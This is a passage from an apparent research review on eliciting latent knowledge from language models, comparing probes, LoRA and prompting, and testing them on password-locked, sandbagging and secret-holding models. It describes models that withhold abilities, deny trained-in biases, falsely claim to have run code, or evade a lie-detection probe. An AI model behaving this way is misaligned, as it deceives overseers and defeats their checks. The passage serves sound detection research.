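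Small updates can work even on a network that has learned nothing. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a model with random weights and added one trainable number that rescales its logits. A rank-16 adapter then stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained model with the same addition. This experiment measured memorisation, but random networks can also learn real tasks. In *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks* (2018), an image network with 0.83 million trained parameters and the rest frozen at random values reached 21.8% accuracy on 200 categories, where guessing would give 0.5%. With 6.1 million trained parameters, it reached 35.5%. Training 0.83 million parameters therefore gave about 60% of the larger run's improvement over guessing, although the network had no latent knowledge of images. But 0.83 million is still thousands of times more than the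 10 to 100 parameters used by Donoway and colleagues, whose result is harder to explain without latent knowledge.

The number of parameters needed to elicit a behaviour is more informative when compared with the number needed for a behaviour the model does not tend towards. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained random fractions of LoRA adapters on different behaviours. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a hidden tendency to claim that it ran code when it did not. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter. Two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0%. The difference disappeared with too few parameters, which produced none of the behaviours, and with the whole adapter, which produced all three.

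Even with controls, the number of parameters needed depends on more than what the model knows. Kane and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B learned to express distress with 5% of the adapter's parameters but needed at least 25% to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can almost certainly write Greek, so the higher number must reflect how unusual the behaviour is for it. A latent answer could require many parameters to elicit for the same reason.

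Restricting the kind of change addresses the problem more directly than restricting the number of parameters. The LessWrong post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes splitting a model's weights into components and training only how strongly each one acts. Training can then amplify, suppress or invert existing components but cannot add new ones. Success under this restriction would be stronger evidence of elicitation, although the existing components might still combine into a procedure the model had never used.

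## Choosing examples and test splits to detect overfitting

A researcher can check whether a method memorised its training examples by testing it on items that differ from them in some chosen way, but not by counting its trained parameters. Each way of splitting the data detects some kinds of memorisation and misses others.

Suppose a researcher has 100 rows, each made of one repeated letter. Ten different letters are used, and each has one row of every length from 21 to 30. A lookup table stores 80 of the rows with their correct counts. Given a new row, it finds the stored row closest in width and returns that row's count. All letters are equally wide, so the table can match rows of the same length without being able to count.

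If the researcher picks the 80 rows at random, a length is missing from the table only if all ten of its rows land among the 20 test rows. The chance of that happening to at least one length is about one in ten million, so the table scores 100%. If the researcher instead puts all the rows for lengths 23 and 27 in the test set, the two sets are as large as before, but the table has no entry for either length, so it scores 0%.

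A method that fits a straight line to widths and counts scores 100% on both splits. The answer-held-out split therefore distinguishes a general rule from stored answers, but it doesn't show whether the model already had the rule or learned it in training. A method can also score unfairly low on this split, as did the probe that learned never to predict a count missing from its training data.

### Four ways to split the data

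| Split | Test items | A good score rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | New items of the same kinds | Memorising single items | Stored answers, clues from a template |
| Answer-held-out | Answers that never occur in training | Stored answers | A rule learned in training |
| Problem types held out | New structures or templates | Clues specific to one type | Clues that all types share |
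| Easy to hard | Harder items than any in training | Learning the hard material from the labels | Learning only the answer format |

A test split for yes/no questions can't hold out answers, because both answers must appear in training. Villuri and colleagues held out whole logical structures instead. Each of their 30 structures appears in 20 subject areas, so a random split with 80% of the problems for training would put about 16 versions of each structure in the training set. If a structure's true conclusion is always a positive statement, a probe could memorise that and reject the negated version in the remaining four or so subjects without using the premises.

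Reporting a separate score for each type of held-out item can reveal large differences that a single overall score hides. On an extended set of false conclusions, their probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.994 for conclusions that a rule had negated, but only 0.76 to 0.81 when the false conclusion named the wrong thing from the premises. Most false conclusions in the main set were reversals, so the overall AUC of 0.964 on that set mostly measures performance on an easy type.

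The items used to choose a layer or decide when to stop training need to be split from the training data in the same way as the test items. If the development set is chosen at random, the lookup table and the straight line both score 100%, and the researcher has no reason to prefer the line.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

People can label easy questions more cheaply and reliably than hard ones, so it would be useful if easy examples were enough to elicit answers to hard questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with prompting, linear probes and QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at low precision. The main model was Llama 2 70B. Prompts contained 8 or 10 examples, while the probes and QLoRA had 160.

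The table gives accuracy in per cent when the training and test questions covered the same range of difficulty.

| Test | No examples | 8–10 in the prompt | Probe, 160 | QLoRA, 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 85.9 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| MMLU (high-school and college science and maths) | 48.3 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | 62.4 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.4 |
| StrategyQA, with written reasoning | – | 72.9 | – | 75.1 |
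| GSM8K (school maths), with written reasoning | 4.8 | 56.2 | – | 52.6 |

Prompting beat both forms of training in every comparison but one, using at most a sixteenth as many examples. These results may overstate prompting's advantage, because QLoRA training generally ran for only about 12 updates, compared with at least 6,250 in Zhang and colleagues' work, and its settings were chosen on a smaller model.

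To measure easy-to-hard generalization, Hase and colleagues tested only on hard questions and calculated how much of the gain from hard examples they could get from easy ones:

share recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

On ARC, easy meant questions for grades 3 to 5 and hard meant grade 8. On MMLU, easy meant high school and hard meant college. With prompting, the share recovered was 96% (±10 points, 95% confidence interval) on ARC, 97% (±59) on MMLU, 79% (±60) on GSM8K and 72% (±93) on StrategyQA. The paper summarises these results as 70% to 100%, but most of them are very uncertain, and the StrategyQA result is compatible with no recovery at all. The hard test sets for MMLU, GSM8K and StrategyQA had only 333 to 603 questions. The share is also a ratio of two small differences, which magnifies errors in the three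 accuracies used to calculate it.

Prompts also seem to recover less of the gain as the difficulty gap between their examples and the test questions widens. On college questions, prompts with 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain, and prompts with 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

Third-grade science questions don't teach college physics, so when they raise accuracy on college questions, the model probably had the knowledge already. But the examples may have helped only by showing it the answer format. Hase and colleagues tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivial questions in the same format. In three of four comparisons, the best set of real examples did significantly better than the other sets, so the format is not the whole explanation. They did not repeat the test on GSM8K, where a score of 4.8% without examples suggests that the format was a large part of the problem. They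 also could not check whether Llama 2 had seen the test questions in its original training. If it had, the prompt may have brought out memorised answers, which are still latent answers but are not evidence that the model can solve hard problems.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared probes with LoRA on a different task, predicting whether a model's own answer is correct. They used six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, and three kinds of classifier:

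- A probe on the last layer, which was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier.
- The same probe with a rank-8 LoRA added to the model.
- A LoRA with a prompt that asks the model whether the answer is correct.

The classifiers were trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, which was not one of the 16. On multiple-choice questions, the probe was enough to beat methods that require no training, such as asking the model how confident it was. On open-ended questions, good results required LoRA.

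LoRA with a prompt also transferred better than a probe. After training on multiple-choice answers, it judged open-ended answers better than a probe trained on open-ended answers did. Probes trained on multiple-choice answers transferred poorly to open-ended ones.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one but kept the original labels. A classifier trained on such data can learn only which questions a model tends to get wrong. LoRA with a prompt still did about as well as the ordinary probe, but much worse than when it was trained on the real answers. Classifiers trained on text embeddings from a separate model also matched the probe. The probe could therefore have succeeded just by recognising hard questions, whereas LoRA trained on the real answers had learned something about them.

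That may have been a new skill, or one that isn't specific to the model's own knowledge. After training, Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B itself did.

They also tested LoRA with a prompt on 62 programming problems, although the training data contained no code. The AUC for Llama 2 7B rose from 0.57 for the untrained model to 0.80. However, Llama solved only two of the problems (3.2%), so its AUC depends on where the classifier ranked those two solutions. Mistral 7B solved 17, so its rise from 0.66 to 0.85 is more convincing.

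### Does LoRA overfit more than a probe?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, found the opposite in a quick, informal trial, where his LoRA-based classifier did worse than a linear probe. He suggested that more flexible methods are more likely to overfit to the training distribution, since even a lightly regularized probe can easily fit the training set. He added that he might not have tried enough settings.

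Published comparisons support this explanation only in part. LoRA had a clear advantage when Kapoor and colleagues changed the question format, where it should have done badly if it generally overfitted to the training distribution. Their 16 training datasets may have protected it, because a clue that works on one dataset often fails on another. With 160 examples from a single dataset, Hase and colleagues found QLoRA level with the probe on ARC and MMLU and 2.4 points behind it on StrategyQA. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on counting, LoRA on all layers did much worse than LoRA on one layer.

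*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a later paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, including Roger, compares methods on a related task, detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training. It reports that finetuning only the model's final layer produced a better detector than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, while linear probes matched a classifier 2% of the model's size. So training more parameters helped on this task.

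These results are consistent with LoRA overfitting when the training examples are few or alike and beating a probe when they are many and varied. This is only a guess, because none of these studies changed the variety of the examples while keeping everything else the same.

Roger also wondered whether penalizing changes to the model's activations would have helped. Kapoor and colleagues used a similar penalty, on changes to the model's output probabilities. It reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 29.9% to 10.8%, but raised the AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks items, only from 0.702 to 0.716. If Roger's LoRA ranked items badly, a penalty of this kind might not have been enough.

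A fair comparison also gives the probe a suitable prompt. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* found that the prompt was important for LoRA, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a prompt about the task before reading the hidden states significantly improves probes. The benefit was greatest when there was little training data and when the test data differed from the training data, the conditions in which overfitting does the most harm.

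### Many poor labels or a few good ones

A researcher with a fixed budget can often choose between a few reliable labels and many unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on yes/no versions of standard language tasks. They took the reliable labels from the datasets and generated the unreliable ones with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They then finetuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA, first on the unreliable labels and then on the reliable ones.

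The table assumes that a good label costs $1 and a poor one $0.10. Accuracies are averages over three tasks, in per cent.

| Budget | LoRA | LoRA with two examples in the prompt | Best share of poor labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 63 | 100% |
| $65 | 70 | 75 | 100% |
| $257 | 77 | 77 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 84 | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87 | 88 | 0% |

With $65, it was best to buy about 650 poor labels, because 65 good ones were too few to train on. With $257, it was best to buy a mixture of roughly 1,200 poor labels and 130 good ones. The poor labels improve the model until further ones add little, and the good labels then improve it more per dollar. With $4,097, there were enough good labels to make the poor ones unnecessary.

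The prices are invented, so the budgets at which the best choice changes do not generalize. Mixing helped less when the poor labels came from a better model, because those labels worked well enough alone.

Adding two examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points. The quality of the labels in these examples hardly mattered, whereas the quality of the training labels mattered a lot. One explanation is that the examples in the prompt only indicate the task, while training also teaches the model to reproduce the labels, including their errors.

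In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, prompting without any training reached only 58%, when guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence against prompting in general. Hase and colleagues got strong results from prompting, though their main model was much larger. Mallen and Belrose also used "0" and "1" as the answers, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary labels can make a model's margins useless or even reverse them.

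Hase and colleagues trained probes on MMLU, assuming that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy examples gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones. If hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, the easy ones were usually better value even when all the labels were correct.

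Random labelling errors mostly slow learning down, but errors that follow a visible feature of the text can teach a classifier to detect that feature. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade open-ended answers. On five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human estimates by 8.7 points on average. Estimates from matching the text of the reference answer differed by 16.8 points, and this method is also more likely to favour one way of wording an answer.

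### Signs of overfitting

Training accuracy near 100% is weak evidence that a linear classifier will generalize. A linear classifier on d numbers can fit any yes/no labels for up to d + 1 examples, as long as no three examples lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. A hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so a classifier trained on it can fit 3,585 such examples perfectly even if the labels are random.

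A better sign of overfitting is a held-out score that falls while training accuracy keeps rising. Mallen and Belrose checked the AUC on held-out items at least every 50 updates, stopped after four checks in a row without an improvement of at least 0.01, and kept the version with the highest AUC. They included the labels for these checks in the total number of labels used, which is fair because the method needs more labels than its training set contains.

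If a method's gain disappears when its training questions are rewritten in a template that does not appear in training, this suggests that the method has learned the wording or layout of those questions. For a classifier of answers, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions is a demanding version of this test.

A researcher who chose the layer, learning rate or stopping point by test score can roughly estimate how much this inflated the result by choosing again without the test data and comparing the two test scores.

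One can test whether the labels track answer length by training a classifier on length alone, with the same split. If this classifier does nearly as well as the probe, the probe may have learned little beyond length. The corresponding test for question difficulty is to replace the answers while keeping the labels, as Kapoor and colleagues did.

### How many examples each method used

Some of these studies varied the number of examples. Others used a single fixed number, so they do not show whether fewer would have been enough. The table therefore lists how many examples each study used separately from any evidence of how many were needed.

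| Method and task | Study | Examples used | Evidence on the number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a bias towards one answer | Bhatt and Ivanova | About 100 | Enough for a stable correction |
| Prompting, question answering | Hase and colleagues | 8–10 | More examples helped little |
| Prompting, facts from bare pairs | Wu and colleagues | 50 | Accuracy levelled off |
| Linear probe, choosing an option | Hase and colleagues | 160 | Also tried 10 to 320 |
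| Linear probe, logic problems | Villuri and colleagues | 1,160 per round | Not tested |
| Linear probe, factual answers | *Inside-Out* | 2,000 questions | 1,000 did almost as well |
| QLoRA, question answering | Hase and colleagues | 160 | Not tested |
| LoRA with a prompt, judging answers | Kapoor and colleagues | About 20,000 | 1,000 did almost as well |
| LoRA, MMLU with Llama 3 8B | Mallen and Belrose | Up to 1,024 or more | 1,024 did not work reliably |
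| LoRA, counting, ciphers and acronyms | Zhang and colleagues | 2,000–8,000, 50 passes | Not tested |
| Finetuning a 32B model on reasoning | *Scale-Dependent Elicitation* | 29 traces | Too few for smaller models |

Kapoor and colleagues tried as few as 200 graded answers. About 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

The size of the model also matters. With 256 or 1,024 good labels on MMLU, Mallen and Belrose got most of the available accuracy from Llama 3 70B but not reliably from the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples. Part of this difference may arise because both Llama models had to learn a new output layer from the labels, while GPT-4o-mini used its existing scores for "Yes" and "No".

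The test set also has to be large enough. If exactly one of two methods is right on a share d of n independent test questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about

√(d/n)

With d = 20%, a three-point difference equals twice its standard error at about 890 questions. Questions that share a template are not independent, so 890 variants of 30 problems provide less evidence than 890 separate problems. Villuri and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole structures instead of single items.

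## Testing the methods on models trained to withhold answers

When a model makes an ordinary error and a probe finds no correct answer, researchers usually can't tell whether the model lacks the answer or the probe missed it. Some researchers therefore train models to answer wrongly, or not at all, under conditions they choose. Because these models still answer correctly under other conditions, the researchers know which answers there are to find and can score each method on how much it recovers.

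A complete test also needs models that do not hold the answer. If a method recovers the answer from those models, it is computing the answer itself or using clues in the text.

### Reading withheld answers from hidden states

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues finetuned eight models of 0.4 to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 yes/no tasks, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. On addition, for example, it accepts a sum under Bob's name if the first digit is one too high. The errors follow this kind of rule rather than simply reversing the correct answers.

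They trained linear probes on up to 4,000 examples with Alice's name and tested them on up to 1,000 with Bob's. The best probe used contrast pairs, which means it read the hidden states for both possible answers to a question. They measured how much a probe recovered of the gap between the AUC of a probe trained to follow Bob's answers (0.53 on average) and that of a probe trained and tested on Alice's (0.89). The best probe recovered 89% of this gap, for an AUC of about 0.85. The 75% mentioned earlier comes from a harder test, in which they trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUC there was 0.79.

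A probe trained with the correct answers on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so most of what the probes trained on Alice's prompts missed was also in the hidden states. Those probes fell short because they did not transfer perfectly to Bob's prompts.

A probe trained only on Alice's prompts can learn to track either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same on those prompts. In late layers, the probes sometimes tracked the coming answer, which is wrong on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that reached 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. For example, if the best layer had an AUC of 0.95, they would take the earliest layer with an AUC of at least 0.93. The same problem arises for any probe trained on questions that an ordinary model answers correctly.

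Probes fitted without labels were less useful. CCS's recovery fell from 54% when it was fitted on Alice's easy examples to 15% when it was fitted on all the examples.

To build a yes/no probe, researchers also need to know what they are looking for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested methods that don't require this. They trained models to use a secret without stating it. Versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, or answered as if they knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction that appeared in the prompt only in encoded form. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from one conversation, with or without extra information from the hidden states.

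The extra information came from the logit lens, a search for the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to a hidden state, or descriptions of active features in a sparse autoencoder. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same information from the original model, which did not have the secret. The table gives the auditor's success rate in per cent, except for the encoded instruction, where it gives a similarity rating out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

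| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| With logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| With logit lens on the original model | 19.4 | 13.3 | 51.5 |
| With similar tokens | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| With similar tokens from the original model | 29.9 | 27.4 | 49.3 |
| With feature descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
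| With feature descriptions from the original model | 19.0 | 6.0 | 50.0 |

Information from the original model was almost always useless or misleading, so the gains came from what the finetuned models had learned. But no method did best on every secret, so someone looking for an unknown secret would not know which one to trust. Similar tokens helped most with the encoded instruction, and feature descriptions helped most with the user's gender. The logit lens made guesses about the encoded instruction worse.

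When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the models mostly refused. Reading the models' hidden states still raised the auditor's success at identifying the user's gender from 50.5% to 87.0%, but raised its success on the secret word only from 1.1% to 4.1%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without representing the word internally, which leaves nothing for these methods to detect. Having the model complete a partly written message worked better than any hidden-state method, scoring above 90% on both the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

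An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for finding the secret word from hidden states. The finetuning data was so narrow that the models' hidden states were always biased towards the secret, which made it unrealistically easy to find. Mallen and colleagues also finetuned each model on a single task, so their probes may have had a similar advantage.

### Recovering withheld abilities by finetuning

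In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models of about 7 billion parameters that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. They finetuned these models on correct solutions, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

| Task | Problems in total | Good solutions needed for most of the hidden performance |
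|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Often 1 |
| Maths | 12,500 | Often 1 |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Often 1, but never the full performance |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred |

They held back 20% of the problems for testing. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the programming result is a very clear case of elicitation. MMLU probably required more examples because each answer is one of four letters, which is at most two bits of information, whereas a written solution shows the model how to behave at every token.

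Training on examples from one area of maths in which the model was hiding answers restored its performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. Training on an area in which the model had hidden nothing was not very effective.

Finetuning recovered less under several other conditions:

- **Poor solutions:** Training on solutions by Llama 7B, which were often wrong, made the models better than Llama 7B but often left them far below their hidden performance, however many solutions they saw.
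- **Solutions the model can't imitate well:** This is the likely reason why the models never fully recovered on explaining errors in code.
- **No solutions, only grades:** Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own correct answers, so it needs some to start from. It recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining errors, but did worse on maths, where the imitated model was very weak. When a model produced random tokens, it recovered nothing.

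The third condition also affects natural errors. If a model always answers "20" for a row of 23 letters, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared finetuning, prompting and steering on password-locked models and on a new kind of model that is harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the actual ability of both kinds, but steering did not. On programming, only finetuning worked on the new kind. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends finetuning wherever possible. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a range of models that state things they seem to believe are false. Of the methods it tested, the best were prompts that encourage honesty and finetuning on general examples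 of it.

Finetuning can also leave a model's ordinary answers unchanged. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model writes its reply. The model then reviews the reply with the adapter on and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

Their main test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that had learned invented biases, such as adding a country's population in parentheses, but denied having them. They trained the adapter either on 3,153 reviews of replies by ordinary Llama or on 1,961 reviews of the biased model's own replies. Neither set included reviews of the invented biases. The table gives the results in per cent, based on 1,000 to 2,000 replies per condition.

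| Reviewer | Biased replies failed | Clean replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model without the adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 |
| Adapter, trained on ordinary Llama's replies | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Adapter, trained on the biased model's replies | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Adapter on only after the reply, ordinary Llama's replies | 78.0 | 91.5 |
| Adapter on only after the reply, biased model's replies | 96.6 | 78.0 |

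Ordinary Llama never learned the biases, yet it failed 46.1% of the biased replies, so many of them look suspicious even to an outside reader. The table doesn't include an ordinary Llama with the same review training, which might have caught many more. The last two rows test the original hidden states more strictly, because the adapter stays off while the model processes its reply and so can't change how the model reads the text. The average of the two accuracies in those rows was 84.8% and 87.3%, compared with 96.0% for each of the two ordinary adapters.

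The written reviews are stronger evidence that the model revealed its own knowledge. Many of them mentioned an invented Oxford study associated with the biases. Dietz and colleagues also report that when they switched the adapter on in an empty conversation, the model often listed its biases, such as asking for tips when it writes in German. The conversation contained no reply to draw clues from, and an outside reader could not have guessed such a bias. They do not count how often the model gave these answers.

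They also tried to separate self-knowledge from visible clues in an experiment with Gemma 3 12B. Pairing replies with the wrong system prompts lowered the adapter's accuracy by 9.2 points when it was trained on Gemma's own replies and by 4.5 points when it was trained on another model's. Gemma could not have remembered reasons for replies it never wrote, so they attribute the 4.5 points to visible clues and the remaining 4.7 to knowledge of its own reasoning. They call the estimate approximate. The main results come from one training run per configuration and use the best of two to four review prompts.

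### Unlearning as a control for missing knowledge

A method that finds withheld answers should fail when the model no longer has the knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this with a probe based on the Concealed Information Test. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

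The probe reads the hidden state h at the last token of each answer option. Dingeto fits a direction w on questions that the model is known to answer correctly:

w = average over questions of (h of the correct option − mean h of the wrong options)

For a new question, the probe picks the option with the largest w·h. Because it compares options for the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't raise its accuracy. On Gemma 2 9B, ten questions with known answers were enough for an accuracy of 0.82, and using up to 160 gave no clear improvement. Someone still has to know the right answers to those ten questions, although Dingeto describes the method as needing no labelled set of true statements.

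The table gives balanced accuracy, and guessing among four options scores 0.25 on this measure. Unknown questions are those the model can't answer reliably even when it tries.

| Model | Withheld or removed answers | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to withhold | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to withhold by imitating a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
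| Two models from *The Elicitation Game* | 0.93 and 0.90 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after unlearning biology | 0.36 and 0.38 | 0.35 |

The abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for recognition in trained models, which omits the model with 0.63. That model's 95% confidence interval is 0.52 to 0.74, so the probe still did clearly better than on unknown questions.

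Unlearning is training meant to remove a subject from a model. It lowered recognition in Gemma from 0.85 to 0.39, and the confidence interval for 0.39 overlaps the one for unknown questions. In Qwen, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.85 to 0.36 with one unlearning method, RMU, and to 0.38 with another, NPO. In a third model, Zephyr 7B, it fell from 0.91 to only 0.46 and 0.51. Unlearning one subject also lowered recognition in others. When Dingeto trained Gemma to unlearn only cybersecurity, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry.

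These results show that the probe does not always give a confident answer. It is less certain that unlearning removed the knowledge. RMU works by disrupting the hidden states for the chosen subject, which could prevent the probe from detecting answers that remain in the weights. Dingeto accepts that light finetuning can restore some of what unlearning seems to remove. Low recognition therefore shows only that the probe can't read the answer from these hidden states; another method might still recover it.

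The probe's advantage over the model's outputs also varied. Dingeto tested how well a probe and a detector that used only outputs could separate withheld answers from unknown ones in the models from *The Elicitation Game*. On the password-locked model, the probe had an AUC of 0.892 and the output detector had 0.845. On the model that is harder to unlock, the probe had 0.848 and the output detector had 0.860. Combining the detectors raised the AUC to 0.929 on the first model and 0.899 on the second. The outputs were informative because these models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. In a separate experiment, the output detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as confidence in the wrong answers rose, while the probe's stayed near 0.95.

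The probe failed on a model trained to evade it, recognizing answers no better than it did for questions the model did not know. Dingeto first reported that a probe fitted before this training still worked, but withdrew the claim after finding that the test included questions used to fit the probe. The probe scored 0.681 on those questions and 0.367 on new ones.

### How closely trained withholding resembles ordinary error

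One reason to think that trained withholding resembles errors models make without such training is where the right answer appears in the network. In the models that Mallen and colleagues trained, probes on middle layers found the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the wrong output. Dingeto's probe on Gemma 2 9B was also most accurate in the middle, at layer 24 of 43, and its accuracy fell towards the level for unknown questions near the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* describes a similar pattern in letter-counting errors, which no one trained the models to make.

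The results also don't seem to depend entirely on teaching models to withhold answers at the end of training. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models that withheld an ability from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking comparable models that learned to withhold later, but still few examples. These models had only 18 million parameters and worked on an artificial task, so it is unclear whether the same ratio applies to large models.

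There are stronger reasons to expect a difference. A single good example may be enough to unlock a password-locked model on a whole range of tasks, whereas a prior affects each question differently. It helps when the row has 20 letters and hurts when it has 23. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that real models may hide abilities in more complicated ways. They also note that their models learned the good answers they give with the password from a model trained specifically for the task, which may make the hidden ability easier to recover than a natural one.

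This difference could be tested by training Llama 3 on a handful of correctly counted rows. If it holds the right counts in the way that a locked model holds its ability to program, its answers for other lengths should improve greatly. Zhang and colleagues used at least 2,000 training sequences and did not test smaller numbers. Since counts are short answers, like the letters in MMLU, a few hundred examples might be a fairer standard than a single example.

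The trained models also hold their answers more firmly than most models that make ordinary errors. In the tests that separate withheld answers from unknown ones, Dingeto counts a question as known only if the original model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. Models tend to make ordinary errors on questions that are hard for them, where the right answer may be only slightly more readable than the wrong ones. A probe that finds 85% of firmly held answers could therefore miss most of the weakly held ones.

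A withholding model may not work out the right answer when it gives the wrong one. Good performance with a password shows that the model can produce the answer, but without the password it may skip the work, as the models with a secret word could when they refused. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving find a related problem for lie detection. Trained models often don't believe the opposite of what they say, which is a basic requirement for lying, so earlier results are hard to interpret. A post about the study, also titled *Did you lie?*, reports only limited evidence of hidden beliefs in most of the seven model families surveyed. The models may have come to believe the false statement, or may produce it as a reflex.

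Whether a model believes a latent answer matters less than whether the right answer can be recovered. But if the model gives wrong answers without first working out the right ones, a probe may find nothing because the model holds no right answer to find. Researchers who count that result as a failure will underestimate the probe.

Dietz and colleagues' results also suggest that methods that work on deliberate misbehaviour may miss plain mistakes. Their adapter did well on most kinds of misconduct left out of its training, but very badly on invented statistics. They suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false. Models probably make many ordinary errors in the same way.

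However, an answer can be harder to detect in a model trained to withhold it than in one that makes a natural error. Finetuning taught the models with a secret word to avoid that word, and the logit lens showed little trace of it when they refused. In Llama-3.2-1B's natural counting error, by contrast, the correct "10" stayed among the top five candidates through the last layers.

Models trained to withhold answers are therefore better for finding a method's weaknesses than for estimating how often it will succeed on ordinary errors. Steering failed on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, so failed steering is poor evidence that an ordinary model lacks an answer. Success on these models is a useful test of a probe, but its accuracy on weakly held answers still has to be measured on ordinary errors.

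## Deciding whether finetuning revealed knowledge or added it

Researchers who train a model to withhold answers know what it could do beforehand, so they can tell that finetuning has restored an ability rather than created one. When a model makes an ordinary error, they don't know whether it already had the ability. Suppose models A and B have to choose which of four words is encoded by a string of shifted letters. Both start at 25%, no better than guessing, and both reach 87% after finetuning on the same 100 questions. Model A could already decode the words but chose whichever option was most common in text. Model B learned to decode from the 100 questions. Because the two models score the same as each other both before and after finetuning, researchers can't tell from the scores which one already had the skill.

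Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why this matters for safety. If a model already has a dangerous skill, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out, but teaching it the skill would take more of both. Many real cases lie between A and B, as Zhang and colleagues concluded about Llama 3.

### Tests based on scores, data and parameters

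A common argument for elicitation is that there was too little training to teach the skill, as when finetuning on one solved problem unlocked programming ability in the password-locked models. The argument is weak for simpler skills, because a single acronym may be enough to teach a model to take the first letter of each word, even if it has never formed an acronym before.

The number of examples is also a crude measure of how much the training data contained, because one reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

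Counting the trained parameters has a similar weakness, because a short new rule can fit in very few of them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated that language models store two bits of knowledge per parameter for facts such as the capital of the United States. At that rate, the 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters trained in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* could hold 20 to 200 bits, and 88 bits are enough for a table that decodes all 26 letters.

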